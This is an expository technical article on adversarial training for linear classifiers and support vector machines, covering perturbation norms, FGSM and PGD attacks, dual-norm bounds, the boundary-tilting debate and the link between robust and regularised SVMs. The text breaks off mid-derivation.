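# Adversarial training of linear classifiers and support vector machines: what it protects against and what it costs

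## Linear classifiers, support vector machines and attacks on their inputs

Adversarial training fits a classifier so that small, deliberate changes to an input are less likely to fool it. The classifier learns from versions of its training examples that are altered to make the current model perform as badly as possible. Most research on the method concerns deep neural networks, where finding the worst alteration is a hard search problem. For linear classifiers, such as logistic regression and the linear support vector machine, the worst alteration has a formula, so researchers can derive much of the training's effect mathematically and then check it against experiments. Linear models are also useful in their own right. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, point to genetics and computational biology, where features far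 outnumber observations and researchers often prefer a simple, heavily constrained model.

### The models and their losses

A linear classifier takes an input x as a list of numbers, called features. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and an offset b, and classifies the input by the sign of the total, w·x + b. The features might be the brightness of each pixel in an image or the number of times each word occurs in an email. The label y is +1 or −1, for example +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The inputs whose total is zero form the decision boundary, which is always flat, like a line in two dimensions or a plane in three.

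The signed score, z = y(w·x + b), is the total multiplied by the label. It is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. Dividing z by the Euclidean length of w gives the distance from the input to the boundary. With weights (2, −1), an offset of 0, and an input (0.5, 0.2) with label +1, the signed score is 0.8, so the classifier is narrowly right.

Training chooses w and b to make some loss small across the training examples. Two losses matter here, and both depend only on z:

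- logistic loss: log(1 + e^(−z))
- hinge loss: max(0, 1 − z)

At z = −2 the logistic loss is about 2.13 and the hinge loss is 3, so both penalize a confident mistake. They differ more on examples the model already classifies correctly. The hinge loss is exactly zero for z ≥ 1, while the logistic loss keeps shrinking as z grows but never reaches zero (at z = 2 it is about 0.13).

Logistic regression minimises the logistic loss. A linear support vector machine, or SVM, minimises the hinge loss plus a penalty on the size of the weights:

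½‖w‖₂² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))

Here ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the weights. The penalty is a form of regularisation, known as weight decay in neural networks. The constant C controls the trade-off between keeping the weights small and avoiding training errors, and a larger C gives a closer fit to the training data. An example with z = 1 lies at distance 1/‖w‖₂ from the boundary, so smaller weights leave a wider empty band, the margin, on either side. A wide margin already seems to offer some defence against small changes to the input, so it is not obvious how much adversarial training adds.

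A kernel SVM scores an input by its similarity to training points. Its score is g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢk(x, xᵢ) + b, where k is a similarity function (the kernel) and the αᵢ are non-negative numbers learned in training, many of them zero. If k(x, xᵢ) = x·xᵢ, the score reduces to w·x + b. A common alternative is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖₂²), which equals 1 when the two points coincide and falls towards zero as they move apart, faster for a larger γ. With this kernel, the boundary can curve or even close around a cluster of points, so the formula for the worst alteration no longer applies.

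### Attacks after training

In an evasion attack, the adversary alters an input after training, without changing the model. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the United States standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes evasion from poisoning, in which the adversary tampers with the training data or the model. Adversarial training defends against evasion.

NIST also sorts attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker has the training data, the form of the model and its settings. A black-box attacker may be able to submit inputs and read the answers, but knows little else. Gray-box attackers fall in between. Few real attackers have white-box access, but a defender who wants to know the worst case has reason to assume it, and secrecy may protect a model less than one would hope. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017,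 first presented in 2013) describes a simulated attacker who knew the features and the type of classifier but had neither its weights nor its training data. The attacker collected other samples, labelled them by querying the target, trained a substitute classifier on them and used the substitute to develop attacks. Against detectors of malicious PDF files trained on 500 files, attacks developed on a substitute trained on 100 samples worked almost as well as attacks made with full knowledge of the detector.

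Even a black-box attacker has some knowledge of the target. Biggio and Roli observe in their 2018 survey, *Wild Patterns*, that someone who attacks a malware detector must at least know what kind of features it uses. For example, adding code that never executes has no effect on a detector that monitors programs as they run.

An attacker who may change anything about an input can easily evade a classifier. A spammer, for instance, can always get through by sending an ordinary email. Any claim of robustness must therefore specify a perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make, and the norm used to measure it. For example, adding the vector (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) to an input with four features is a change of size 0.7 in the ℓ1 norm, 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm and 0.4 in the ℓ∞ norm.

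| Norm | What it measures | Size of (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | largest change to any coordinate | 0.4 |
| L2 | Euclidean length | 0.5 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 |
| L0 | number of coordinates changed | 2 |

The choice of norm is a claim about what the attacker can do cheaply. For images, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, motivated L∞ by the precision of the data: an 8-bit image discards anything below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no good reason to react when every pixel changes by less than that. A limit on how many different words a spammer may alter is an L0 budget. Biggio and colleagues represented a PDF file by counts of its keywords and used L1, which is then simply the number of keywords that the attacker adds. (They allowed additions only, since removing an object is liable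 to corrupt the file. No norm expresses that kind of restriction.)

Budgets in different norms do not convert usefully into each other. Changing every pixel of a 28 × 28 digit image by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, is a change of 0.25 in L∞, 7 in L2, 196 in L1 and 784 in L0. Goodfellow and colleagues allowed their attack this much change. Biggio and colleagues, using the same collection of digits, allowed a total change of about 19.6 in L1, a tenth as much. Their attack could still turn 19 pixels from black to white, while the L∞ attack could not change any pixel by more than 0.25.

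Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the worst change within a stated budget and norm. If a filter classifies 95 of 100 test messages correctly, and no permitted change causes a mistake on 60 of those 95, its clean accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is 60%. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because leaving the input unchanged is always within the budget. For complicated models, experimenters usually report accuracy under a particular attack, which can overstate robust accuracy because a better attack might have found more mistakes.

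Accuracy at a single attack budget can also mislead, so Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against attack strength. The curve starts at the accuracy on clean data, and a classifier that starts higher may lose accuracy faster. In malware detection, only attackers have a motive to alter their files, so Biggio and colleagues fixed false alarms at 0.5% of legitimate files and counted how many malicious files went undetected as the attack budget grew.

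### From attack to training

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, is an attack for an L∞ budget. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input (training uses the gradient with respect to the weights), keeps only the sign of each coordinate, and moves every feature by ε in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

In the small example above, raising the loss means lowering the first feature and raising the second. With ε = 0.3, the input (0.5, 0.2) becomes (0.2, 0.5) and the signed score drops from 0.8 to −0.1, so the classifier gets it wrong. For logistic regression, no other change within the same L∞ limit raises the loss more than this single step. If the model has a curved boundary, the step only approximates the worst change, because the gradient changes along the way.

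Projected gradient descent (PGD) perturbs an input in many small steps, recomputing the gradient before each one. The attacker starts at the original input, or at a random point within the budget, and steps a short distance along the sign of the gradient. If the new point lies outside the allowed set, the attacker moves it back to the nearest allowed point. Under an L∞ budget, this means clipping each feature to within ε of its original value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from many random starting points to see whether some would lead to much worse perturbations than others.

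The attack of Biggio and colleagues already used this sequence of step, check and projection. It lowered the classifier's score directly, whereas FGSM and PGD increase the loss, and this difference can matter for an SVM. An example with z above 1 has zero hinge loss, as do all points close to it, so the gradient of the loss is zero and FGSM would not move the input. The gradient of a linear score is w everywhere, so an attack on the score can still move it.

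Adversarial training puts an attack of this kind inside the training problem. For a linear classifier, with L standing for either loss as a function of the signed score, it reads:

minimise over w and b: (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(yᵢ(w·(xᵢ + δᵢ) + b))

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the perturbation δᵢ that raises the loss most for each training example. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed examples. In practice, one alternates between perturbing the examples against the current weights and adjusting the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed examples. The perturbations must be recomputed after each adjustment because one that worked against the old weights may be harmless against the new ones, while another may have become harmful. For their neural networks, Goodfellow and colleagues used a milder version that gave equal weight to the unaltered and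 perturbed examples.

Mądry and colleagues value this formulation because a small worst-case loss is a guarantee against every allowed attack, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet. With the logistic loss, if the worst-case loss on an example is below log 2 (about 0.69), no permitted change can flip the decision on it. The guarantee holds only for that example, budget and norm. A low worst-case loss on the training set does not by itself ensure a low worst-case loss on new inputs.

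With neural networks, PGD may miss the true maximum of the loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and kept reaching similar loss values, which is encouraging but does not rule out a rare, much worse perturbation. For linear models, Ribeiro and colleagues show that the inner maximum has an exact solution and that the whole problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global. Training can still be slow. They find that repeated FGSM steps with ordinary gradient descent converge slowly, and they propose faster solvers. If an adversarially trained linear classifier still performs poorly after training has converged, the cause must be the model, the data or the choice of budget, rather than a weak attack during training.

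### Origins

The first attacks of this kind were on linear models. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to the wording of a spam email could get it past a linear filter while keeping it readable. Biggio and Roli recount this history to correct the common belief that the field began in 2014 with neural networks.

Those early methods did not work on most classifiers with curved boundaries. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) describes the previous work as limited to linear classifiers and to classifiers that divide the inputs into two sets, one of them convex. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues presented a gradient attack that worked on any classifier with a differentiable score, including kernel SVMs and neural networks. To demonstrate it, they trained a linear SVM on 100 images of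 handwritten digits and altered an image of a 3 until the SVM classified it as a 7. The altered image only weakly resembled a 7.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They mainly studied deep networks, but also tested three linear classifiers of handwritten digits that differed only in weight decay. For each model, they measured the average change per pixel (as a root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1) that was enough to make it misclassify every training image. Going from the lightest to the heaviest weight decay raised this change from 0.062 to 0.14, but also raised the test error from 7.4% to 20%. Random noise did far less harm. At a standard deviation of 0.3, nearly five times the adversarial change, it made the classifier with the lightest weight decay misclassify only 15.6% of the images. Weight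 decay alone therefore provides some resistance but reduces accuracy, which makes it a baseline for adversarial training to improve on.

A year later Goodfellow and colleagues used logistic regression to explain adversarial examples. They argued that linearity is enough to cause them, whereas earlier guesses had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. If a linear model has n weights of average magnitude m, changing every feature by ε in the right direction shifts the score by εmn, so the shift grows with the number of features even though no feature changes by more than ε. Their logistic regression model had an error rate of 1.6% when distinguishing 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised it to 99%. People can still read the altered digits easily, so the attack did not cause these errors by destroying the images.

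The same paper concluded that linear models lack the capacity to resist adversarial perturbation, and that only models with a hidden layer should be trained to do so. A decade later, Ribeiro and colleagues called linear adversarial training promising, though mostly for its accuracy and sparse weights in high-dimensional problems rather than for stopping attackers. Judging between these views requires knowing how the training changes a linear model's loss and weights, how much it reduces accuracy on clean inputs, and which attacks the trained model withstands. The range of attacks matters because a real adversary can exceed the perturbation budget used in training, choose another norm, or design a new attack against the trained weights.

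## The strongest perturbation of a linear classifier

Adding a perturbation δ to an input x changes the signed score of a linear classifier from y(w·x + b) to y(w·x + b) + y(w·δ). Only the last term depends on δ, so an attacker minimizes the score by making y(w·δ) as negative as the budget allows. The best δ depends on the weights, the label and the norm, but not on the input.

### The largest drop in the score

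The product w·δ is a sum of terms wⱼδⱼ, one for each feature, so its size is at most Σ|wⱼ||δⱼ|. Under an L∞ budget no |δⱼ| exceeds ε, which limits the sum to ε times the total of the |wⱼ|, or ε‖w‖₁. Under an L1 budget the |δⱼ| add up to at most ε, and the sum is largest when the whole budget goes on the largest weight, which gives ε‖w‖∞. Under an L2 budget, w·δ is the product of two lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so it cannot exceed ε‖w‖₂. All three limits are cases of Hölder's inequality:

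|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Here ‖w‖_q is the q-th root of Σ|wⱼ|^q, and it is the dual norm for a budget measured in the p-norm. (For p = ∞, q is 1.) The score after an attack of size ε therefore satisfies

y(w·(x + δ) + b) ≥ y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖_q

This is only a limit on the damage. To show that an attacker can reach it, one needs a perturbation that turns the inequality into an equality, and for any finite q this one does:

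δⱼ = −y ε sign(wⱼ) (|wⱼ| / ‖w‖_q)^(q−1)

*Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (2022) uses the same two-part proof for models that predict a number instead of a class. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) studies classifiers under the same family of norms.

Hölder's inequality does not cover an L0 budget, which limits how many features the attacker changes but not how far. With no other limit, the attacker could change any prediction by moving a single feature with nonzero weight far enough. If every feature has a bounded range, changing feature j can lower the score by at most |wⱼ| times the distance from its current value to the end of the range that lowers the score. With a budget of k features, the attacker moves the k features with the largest possible reductions to those ends. This greedy choice is optimal because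 the reductions add up and no choice affects another.

A linear classifier has weights w = (2, −3, 6) and an offset of −0.1. Its input (0.5, 0.4, 0.2) has label +1, and every feature lies between 0 and 1. The signed score is 1.0 − 1.2 + 1.2 − 0.1 = 0.9. The table shows the strongest attack with ε = 0.1 in each of three norms, and the strongest attack that changes one feature.

| Budget | Strongest attack | Drop in score | Perturbation | New score |
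|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 0.1 | every feature moves by ε | ε‖w‖₁ = 1.1 | (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1) | −0.2 |
| L2, 0.1 | a step of length ε along −yw | ε‖w‖₂ = 0.7 | (−0.029, +0.043, −0.086) | 0.2 |
| L1, 0.1 | the whole budget on the largest weight | ε‖w‖∞ = 0.6 | (0, 0, −0.1) | 0.3 |
| L0, 1 feature | the feature with the largest gain moves to the end of its range | 1.8 | (0, +0.6, 0) | −0.9 |

The L0 attacker changes the second feature even though the third has twice the weight. The third feature can fall only from 0.2 to 0, a gain of 1.2, while the second can rise from 0.4 to 1, a gain of 1.8.

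Dividing an input's signed score by the dual norm of the weights gives the smallest budget that brings the input to the boundary. In the example, this is 0.9/11 ≈ 0.082 in L∞, 0.129 in L2 and 0.15 in L1. The robust accuracy of a two-class linear model at budget ε is therefore the share of test inputs whose signed score exceeds ε‖w‖_q. Computing it doesn't require running an attack, and one sorted list of scores gives the accuracy at every budget.

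For L2, the smallest budget that flips the decision is the ordinary distance to the boundary. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, compared this distance with the amount of random noise a linear classifier can tolerate. They proved that the tolerable noise is larger by a factor proportional to √n, where n is the number of features, because a random direction in many dimensions has only a small part of its length along w. They trained a linear SVM to tell 4s from 5s, with every image scaled to length 1. A worst-case change of length 0.08 flipped the decision on average, whereas random changes had to reach a length of 0.97 before more than 1% of them flipped it. The average distance from an image to the nearest image of the other digit was 0.72. Testing a linear classifier with random noise therefore gives almost no idea of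 how it will do against an attacker.

### What a stronger attack would need

The L∞ row of the table gives the perturbation used by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the input is a negative multiple of yw, so a step of ε along its sign is −yε sign(w), the optimal perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues left the label y out of this expression, so their version is correct only for inputs labelled +1. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) restored the label in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* and also described FGSM as the strongest possible L∞ attack on a linear model.

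PGD cannot do better than FGSM on a linear model. Every PGD step has the same sign pattern, so PGD moves towards the point that FGSM reaches in one step, and it falls short if its steps are too few or too small. If a paper reports that a two-class linear model withstood FGSM but failed against PGD at the same L∞ budget, there was probably a mistake in the FGSM attack.

An attacker who wants to do more damage needs a larger budget, a different norm or constraint, or better knowledge of the weights. An L∞ attacker who guesses the signs of some weights wrongly lowers the score by ε times (‖w‖₁ minus twice the total size of the wrongly guessed weights). In the example, a wrong guess about the first feature reduces the drop from 1.1 to 0.7, and the attack fails. A wrong guess about the third feature, which has the largest weight, would raise the score by 0.1. Mistakes about small weights reduce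 the drop only slightly, so a substitute model that gets only the large weights right can still produce a strong attack.

The strongest attack for a given L∞ budget can distort an image more than necessary. FGSM moves every feature with a non-zero weight by the full ε, including the many border pixels of a digit image that barely affect the score. Galloway and colleagues tried a variant that changes each pixel in proportion to its weight, multiplies the result by a large constant and then caps each change at ε. Against a logistic regression model that distinguishes 3s from 7s, the variant caused an error rate of 58.9%, compared with 59.1% for FGSM, and reduced the average L2 distortion from 4.57% to 4.00%.

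### Cases where one gradient step falls short

Pixels cannot go below black or above white, so an attacker must clip any change that leaves this range. Under an L∞ constraint, a single FGSM step followed by clipping is still the strongest attack, because each feature has its own allowed interval and the step moves it to the end that lowers the score. The drop in score can be smaller than ε‖w‖₁, which becomes a pessimistic bound. Images of handwritten digits consist almost entirely of black and white pixels, so clipping blocks many of the changes.

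In L2, clipping does make the single step suboptimal. With a budget of 0.5 in the example, the step would lower the third feature by 0.43, but that feature can fall by only 0.2. After clipping, the perturbation has length 0.33 and gives a drop of 2.13. Using the rest of the budget on the other two features increases the drop to 2.85. A projected attack with several steps can find this better perturbation, so repeated steps help here even though the model is linear.

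A linear model with more than two classes computes a score for each class and picks the highest. *Lecture 33 Attack Overview* (Chan, 2020) describes an attacker who wants the model to choose a particular class. This attack succeeds once that class's score reaches the highest of the other scores. An attacker who only wants a mistake needs any other class to score higher than the true class. The difference between the true class's score and another class's score is itself linear, so the earlier formula gives the most an attacker can reduce it. Finding the exact worst case requires one such calculation for each of the other classes.

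FGSM instead follows the gradient of the softmax loss, the multiclass version of the logistic loss. This gradient is a weighted average of the directions towards all the rival classes, so it may not point towards any of them. Suppose that rivals A and B are each 1 point behind the true class, and that their weights relative to the true class are (2, −1) for A and (−1, 2) for B. With ε = 0.5, FGSM raises both features, which gains each rival only 0.5 points, and the classification doesn't change. Raising the first feature and lowering the second would gain A 1.5 points and change the classification to A. PGD from the original input fails in the same way because the two rivals stay tied at every step, but random starting points can break the tie.

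The difference may hardly matter at large budgets. Goodfellow and colleagues applied FGSM with ε = 0.25 to a softmax classifier for all ten digits and got an error rate of 99.9%.

FGSM computed from the hinge loss does not move an input whose signed score exceeds 1, because the loss has zero gradient there. With the example's weights and ε = 0.1, an attacker can lower a score of 1.05 by 1.1, to −0.05, yet the FGSM test would count the input as robust. The error gets worse as ε grows, because the test still counts every input with a signed score above 1 as robust. Applying the perturbation −yε sign(w) directly, without using the loss, fixes this. Fawzi and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiments by minimising a loss that stays positive until the decision flips.

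**Saturated logistic loss.** The logistic loss always has some slope, so in exact arithmetic the sign of its gradient is always right. Computers round, however. The gradient contains the factor 1 − σ(z), where σ(z) is the probability that the model assigns to the correct class, and in 32-bit arithmetic a program that calculates it this way gets exactly zero once z exceeds about 17. Multiplying the example's weights and offset by 20 raises the score from 0.9 to 18 without moving the boundary. FGSM may then do nothing, while the perturbation in the table still flips the decision. An evaluator who trusted the gradient would conclude that a change of units had made the model robust. (Curved models can have uninformative gradients for less trivial reasons.)

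In *Robust binary classification with the 01 loss*, Xue, Xie and Roshan (2020) trained linear classifiers to minimise the 0–1 loss, which is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. Because this loss has no useful gradient, they concluded that white-box gradient attacks were impossible and attacked through a substitute neural network instead. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the attack reduced a linear SVM's accuracy from 82% to 0% and that of a majority vote of 100 of their classifiers from 83% to 34%.

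The loss lacks a gradient, but an attacker needs only the weights, w. Xue and colleagues themselves point out that anyone who knows w can move each image along it, against the model's prediction. Doing so cut a single classifier's accuracy from 83% to 19%. This attack and the substitute attack used different budgets and targets, so their figures can't show which is stronger. The models' resistance to the substitute attack is still evidence that they are harder to imitate, but it is weak evidence about their robust accuracy.

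### Is linearity the cause?

The argument of Goodfellow and colleagues that linearity causes adversarial examples rests on the L∞ formula and has four steps.

1. Inputs have limited precision, so a classifier has no good reason to react when every feature changes by less than some small ε.
2. In a linear model, the worst change of this kind shifts the score by ε‖w‖₁, which equals ε times the number of features times the average size of a weight.
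3. If the average weight stays the same, this shift grows in proportion to the number of features, so many unnoticeable changes can add up to a large one.
4. Designers of neural networks choose components that behave almost linearly because they are easier to train, so the networks have the same weakness.

They supported the last step with the success of FGSM, which treats the network as linear. With ε = 0.25, FGSM raised the error rate of a neural network trained on digits to 89.4%.

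The second step is the dual-norm formula, but the third is open to dispute. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the original score w·x also grows with the number of features, so the shift need not grow relative to it. They enlarged images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which gave about fifty times as many features, and trained a linear SVM at each size. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of the test images took a change of L2 length 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. Both changes are about 0.16 per pixel (root mean square), so the extra features did not make the classifier more fragile.

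Enlarging an image, though, mostly copies information that was already there, which fits their objection. High dimension matters more when each feature adds a little independent evidence. Suppose an input has 10,000 independent features, each with an average of +0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other, and a standard deviation of 1. No single feature is much use, but there are so many that a classifier that adds them all up is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.06 toward the other class's average, far less than the feature's natural variation, makes the classifier wrong 99.9% of the time.

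Tanay and Griffin also constructed a problem in which a linear classifier with 10,000 features has no adversarial examples. The left half of each 100 × 100 image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. To bring an image to the decision boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, which makes the image ambiguous to a person too. So linearity and high dimension are not enough to produce adversarial examples, at least if we count only images that would not confuse a person.

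Their own explanation is that the boundary is badly tilted. Real data often vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Tilting the boundary along a direction of low variance changes few decisions on real inputs, but brings the boundary close to all of them. An attacker can then push an input across the boundary by moving it in that direction, even though real inputs barely vary that way. They measure the tilt by the angle between w and the difference of the two class means, which is the weight vector of a classifier that assigns each input to the nearer mean. In one of their calculations, the variance is 1 along the main direction and one millionth along another. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° then changes only 0.2% of the decisions. If the main direction joins the class means, the same tilt brings those means about six times closer to the boundary.

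The best evidence for tilting comes from a modified version of the black-and-white problem, with 5% of the images replaced by pure noise. An SVM with suitable regularisation tilted by only 3°, and attacks had to be plainly visible to fool it. An SVM forced to fit every training image tilted by 87°, and barely visible, noise-like changes were enough to fool it. Both models were linear and had the same features and training data, so neither linearity nor dimension can explain the difference. On 3s and 7s, the tilt rose steadily from 4° to 83° as regularisation weakened, and test error was lowest at an intermediate level of regularisation.

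Tanay and Griffin blame the strongest adversarial examples on overfitting, which fits these results but not all of their others. When they rescaled each pixel before training and chose the regularisation for the best accuracy, the SVM had a test error of only 1.2%, slightly better than without rescaling, but was tilted by about 86°. A classifier can therefore have a low test error and still be badly tilted. Regularisation had penalised large weights in the rescaled units, where a pixel that hardly ever varies counts as much as any other.

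A linear classifier can also be fragile without having a tilted boundary. Fawzi and colleagues describe images that contain either a vertical line, with every pixel slightly brightened, or a horizontal line, with every pixel slightly darkened. A linear classifier can classify every image correctly by adding up the brightness of the pixels. Its weights point along the difference of the class means, so its boundary has no tilt. But if the images have four pixels and the brightness shift is 0.05, an attacker can bring any image to the boundary by changing each pixel by 0.05. Fawzi and colleagues prove that no linear classifier with perfect accuracy on this task has a larger average L2 distance to its boundary. A quadratic classifier that detects the direction of the line has an average distance seven times as large. No training method could give a linear classifier that distance without losing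 some accuracy.

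## What adversarial training does to the loss and the weights

An attacker with budget ε can lower the signed score z of an input by ε‖w‖_q and no further, where ‖w‖_q is the dual norm of the weights. The logistic and hinge losses never fall when the score falls, so the perturbation that is worst for the score is also worst for the loss. Adversarial training of a linear classifier therefore amounts to minimising the average of one of these functions over the unaltered training examples:

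- robust logistic loss: log(1 + e^(−z + ε‖w‖_q))
- robust hinge loss: max(0, 1 − z + ε‖w‖_q)

A penalty on the weights replaces the search for perturbations. In the earlier example, with weights (2, −3, 6), a signed score of 0.9 and an L∞ budget of 0.1, the penalty is 1.1. This raises the logistic loss from 0.34 to 0.80 and the hinge loss from 0.1 to 1.2.

Adversarial training of a linear model and weight decay both penalise large weights, but they apply the penalty in different places. Weight decay adds λ‖w‖ (or its square) to the training loss, whatever the scores are, while adversarial training subtracts ε‖w‖_q from each score before computing the loss.

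Doubling all the weights and the offset leaves the boundary where it was but raises the weight decay penalty. Under adversarial training, z and ε‖w‖_q both double, so the effect on the loss depends on which is larger. An example's robust loss falls if it lies farther than ε from the boundary on the correct side, and rises if it lies closer or on the wrong side. Adversarial training therefore discourages large weights only to the extent that training examples are within the attacker's reach.

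### One gradient step

For the logistic loss and an L∞ budget, a gradient step on one example changes weight j by the learning rate times

σ(ε‖w‖₁ − z) · (yxⱼ − ε sign(wⱼ))

The factor σ(ε‖w‖₁ − z) is the probability the model assigns to the wrong label on the perturbed example. It is close to 1 for a confident mistake and close to 0 for an example that stays safely correct under attack. In the bracket, yxⱼ is the example's contribution in ordinary training, and ε sign(wⱼ) pulls wⱼ towards zero.

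In the same example, the input is (0.5, 0.4, 0.2) with label +1. An ordinary step with learning rate 1 changes the weights by (0.14, 0.12, 0.06), and an adversarial step changes them by (0.22, 0.27, 0.05). The adversarial step is larger because the perturbed example is misclassified. It increases the third weight slightly less, though, because the perturbation of 0.1 cancels half of that feature's value of 0.2.

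Over many examples, the question is whether a feature's average contribution outweighs the pull. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, worked this out. In a version from 2018 they used a simple model of the data in which every feature is a biased coin. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and feature j equals the label with probability 0.5 + bⱼ and its opposite otherwise, so its correlation with the label is 2bⱼ. They proved three things about the expected change in a weight during one step:

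1. A weight of zero moves in the direction of the feature's correlation with the label.
2. A weight with the wrong sign shrinks, and it shrinks faster than in ordinary training.
3. A weight with the right sign also shrinks if ε exceeds the absolute correlation 2|bⱼ|. If ε is far enough below the correlation and the weight is still small, the weight grows.

If ε = 0.1 and two features have biases of 0.2 and 0.001, their correlations with the label are 0.4 and 0.002. Adversarial training will therefore increase a small positive weight of 0.05 on the first feature and shrink any weight on the second at a rate proportional to about 0.098. Ordinary training would let the second weight grow slowly. The 2020 version extends the result to the hinge loss and other convex losses, and to features that aren't coins, provided the features in question are independent of the rest given the label.

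These results describe an average step, not the final weights. Setting the gradient of the robust loss to zero shows that a weight of zero is optimal for feature j when half the gap between the feature's averages in the two classes is at most ε. These averages weight each example by its factor σ, so harder examples count more. An attacker who can shift a feature by more than half the gap can make it point to the wrong class on average, so a linear model does better without it.

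If no feature has a large enough gap, the best weights are all zero and the classifier is useless. That would happen in the earlier example of 10,000 weak features if ε were 0.03 or more.

The norm of the budget determines which weights the penalty acts on. Under L∞, the penalty pushes every nonzero weight toward zero with equal strength, which can reduce a small weight to exactly zero. Under L2, the push is proportional to the weight's size, so weak features keep small weights. Under L1, the penalty acts only on the largest weight, which tends to spread the weights evenly.

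Chalasani and colleagues tested the L∞ effect on 1,000 artificial examples, 700 for training and 300 for testing. Eight identical features agreed with the label 70% of the time, and eight others were coin flips. Ordinary training gave the predictive features a total absolute weight of 0.724 and the random ones 0.661. Training with ε = 1 reduced these totals to 0.205 and 0.001. Clean accuracy was 67.6% in both cases.

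The contrast is striking, but ε = 1 is an odd choice. The features are all +1 or −1, so an attacker with that budget can set every feature of every input to zero, and no classifier can then do better than guessing. At the exact minimum of the robust loss, the predictive features also have zero weight, so the remaining 0.205 must be there because the optimiser had not reached the minimum after 200 passes through the data. An ε between 0.1 and 0.4 would make a fairer test, because it would exceed the chance correlations of the random features but stay below the 0.4 correlation of the predictive features. The sweep of ε from 0 to 2 is more convincing. The random weights fell towards zero much faster than the predictive ones, and the model still ranked test examples almost as well when the random weights were nearly zero.

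On the artificial data, an ordinary L1 penalty also removed the random features, though only with a very large coefficient. In the 2020 paper, Chalasani and colleagues measured how far each model's predictions depended on a few features. For logistic regression, an L1 penalty produced almost as much of this dependence as adversarial training did. So the fact that adversarial training removes weak features is little reason to think it is a distinct method for linear models.

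### Robust and regularised support vector machines

For support vector machines, there is an exact theorem. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, imagined an adversary who disturbs the training set as a whole. The adversary has a total budget c and may divide it among the examples in any way. They proved that, if no linear classifier separates the training data perfectly, the following two problems are the same:

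- minimise over w and b: max over Σᵢ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ c of Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·(xᵢ + δᵢ) + b))
- minimise over w and b: c‖w‖_q + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − zᵢ)

The first is a robust SVM with no regularisation. The second is a regularised SVM with no adversary. (The standard SVM penalises the squared length of the weights instead of the length, but this only changes the value of the constant that gives a particular solution.)

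Because the data are not separable, every choice of w and b leaves at least one example on the wrong side. The hinge loss of that example rises by exactly as much as its score falls, so an adversary who uses the whole budget on it raises the total loss by c‖w‖_q. Dividing the budget among several examples can't raise the total loss more, because the hinge loss never rises faster than the score falls. An adversary who can disturb only one example, by up to c, therefore produces the same penalty as one who can spread the budget across all of them.

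The first step fails when the data are separable. Suppose a classifier gives every training example a signed score of at least 3, and c‖w‖_q = 1. The adversary cannot bring any score below 2, so the hinge loss stays at zero, but the formula still adds a penalty of 1. Regularisation therefore guards against a larger loss than the adversary could cause.

The disturbance that a regularised SVM guards against has a total budget, c, shared across all the training examples, so regularisation alone is not adversarial training. With 1,000 training examples and c = 1, the adversary can move one example by 1 or all of them by 0.001. In an evasion attack, each spammer can alter each message by the full ε, regardless of what other spammers do, and the definition of robust accuracy assumes this. Adversarial training therefore gives every example its own budget. Xu and colleagues criticise such "box-type"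 budgets as too conservative. A separate budget of c for each of m examples allows a total disturbance of mc, and they point out that the regularisation coefficient can then be as large as mc. Their criticism is reasonable if the disturbance is measurement noise, which is unlikely to be at its worst for every example at once, but it is weaker if the disturbance comes from an attacker.

How different is the SVM with a budget for each point? Some algebra gives an answer. Let s = 1 + ε‖w‖_q, and divide the weights and the offset by s, which leaves the boundary where it was. Calling the new weights w′ and the ordinary average hinge loss H, the average robust hinge loss becomes

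H(w′, b′) / (1 − ε‖w′‖_q)

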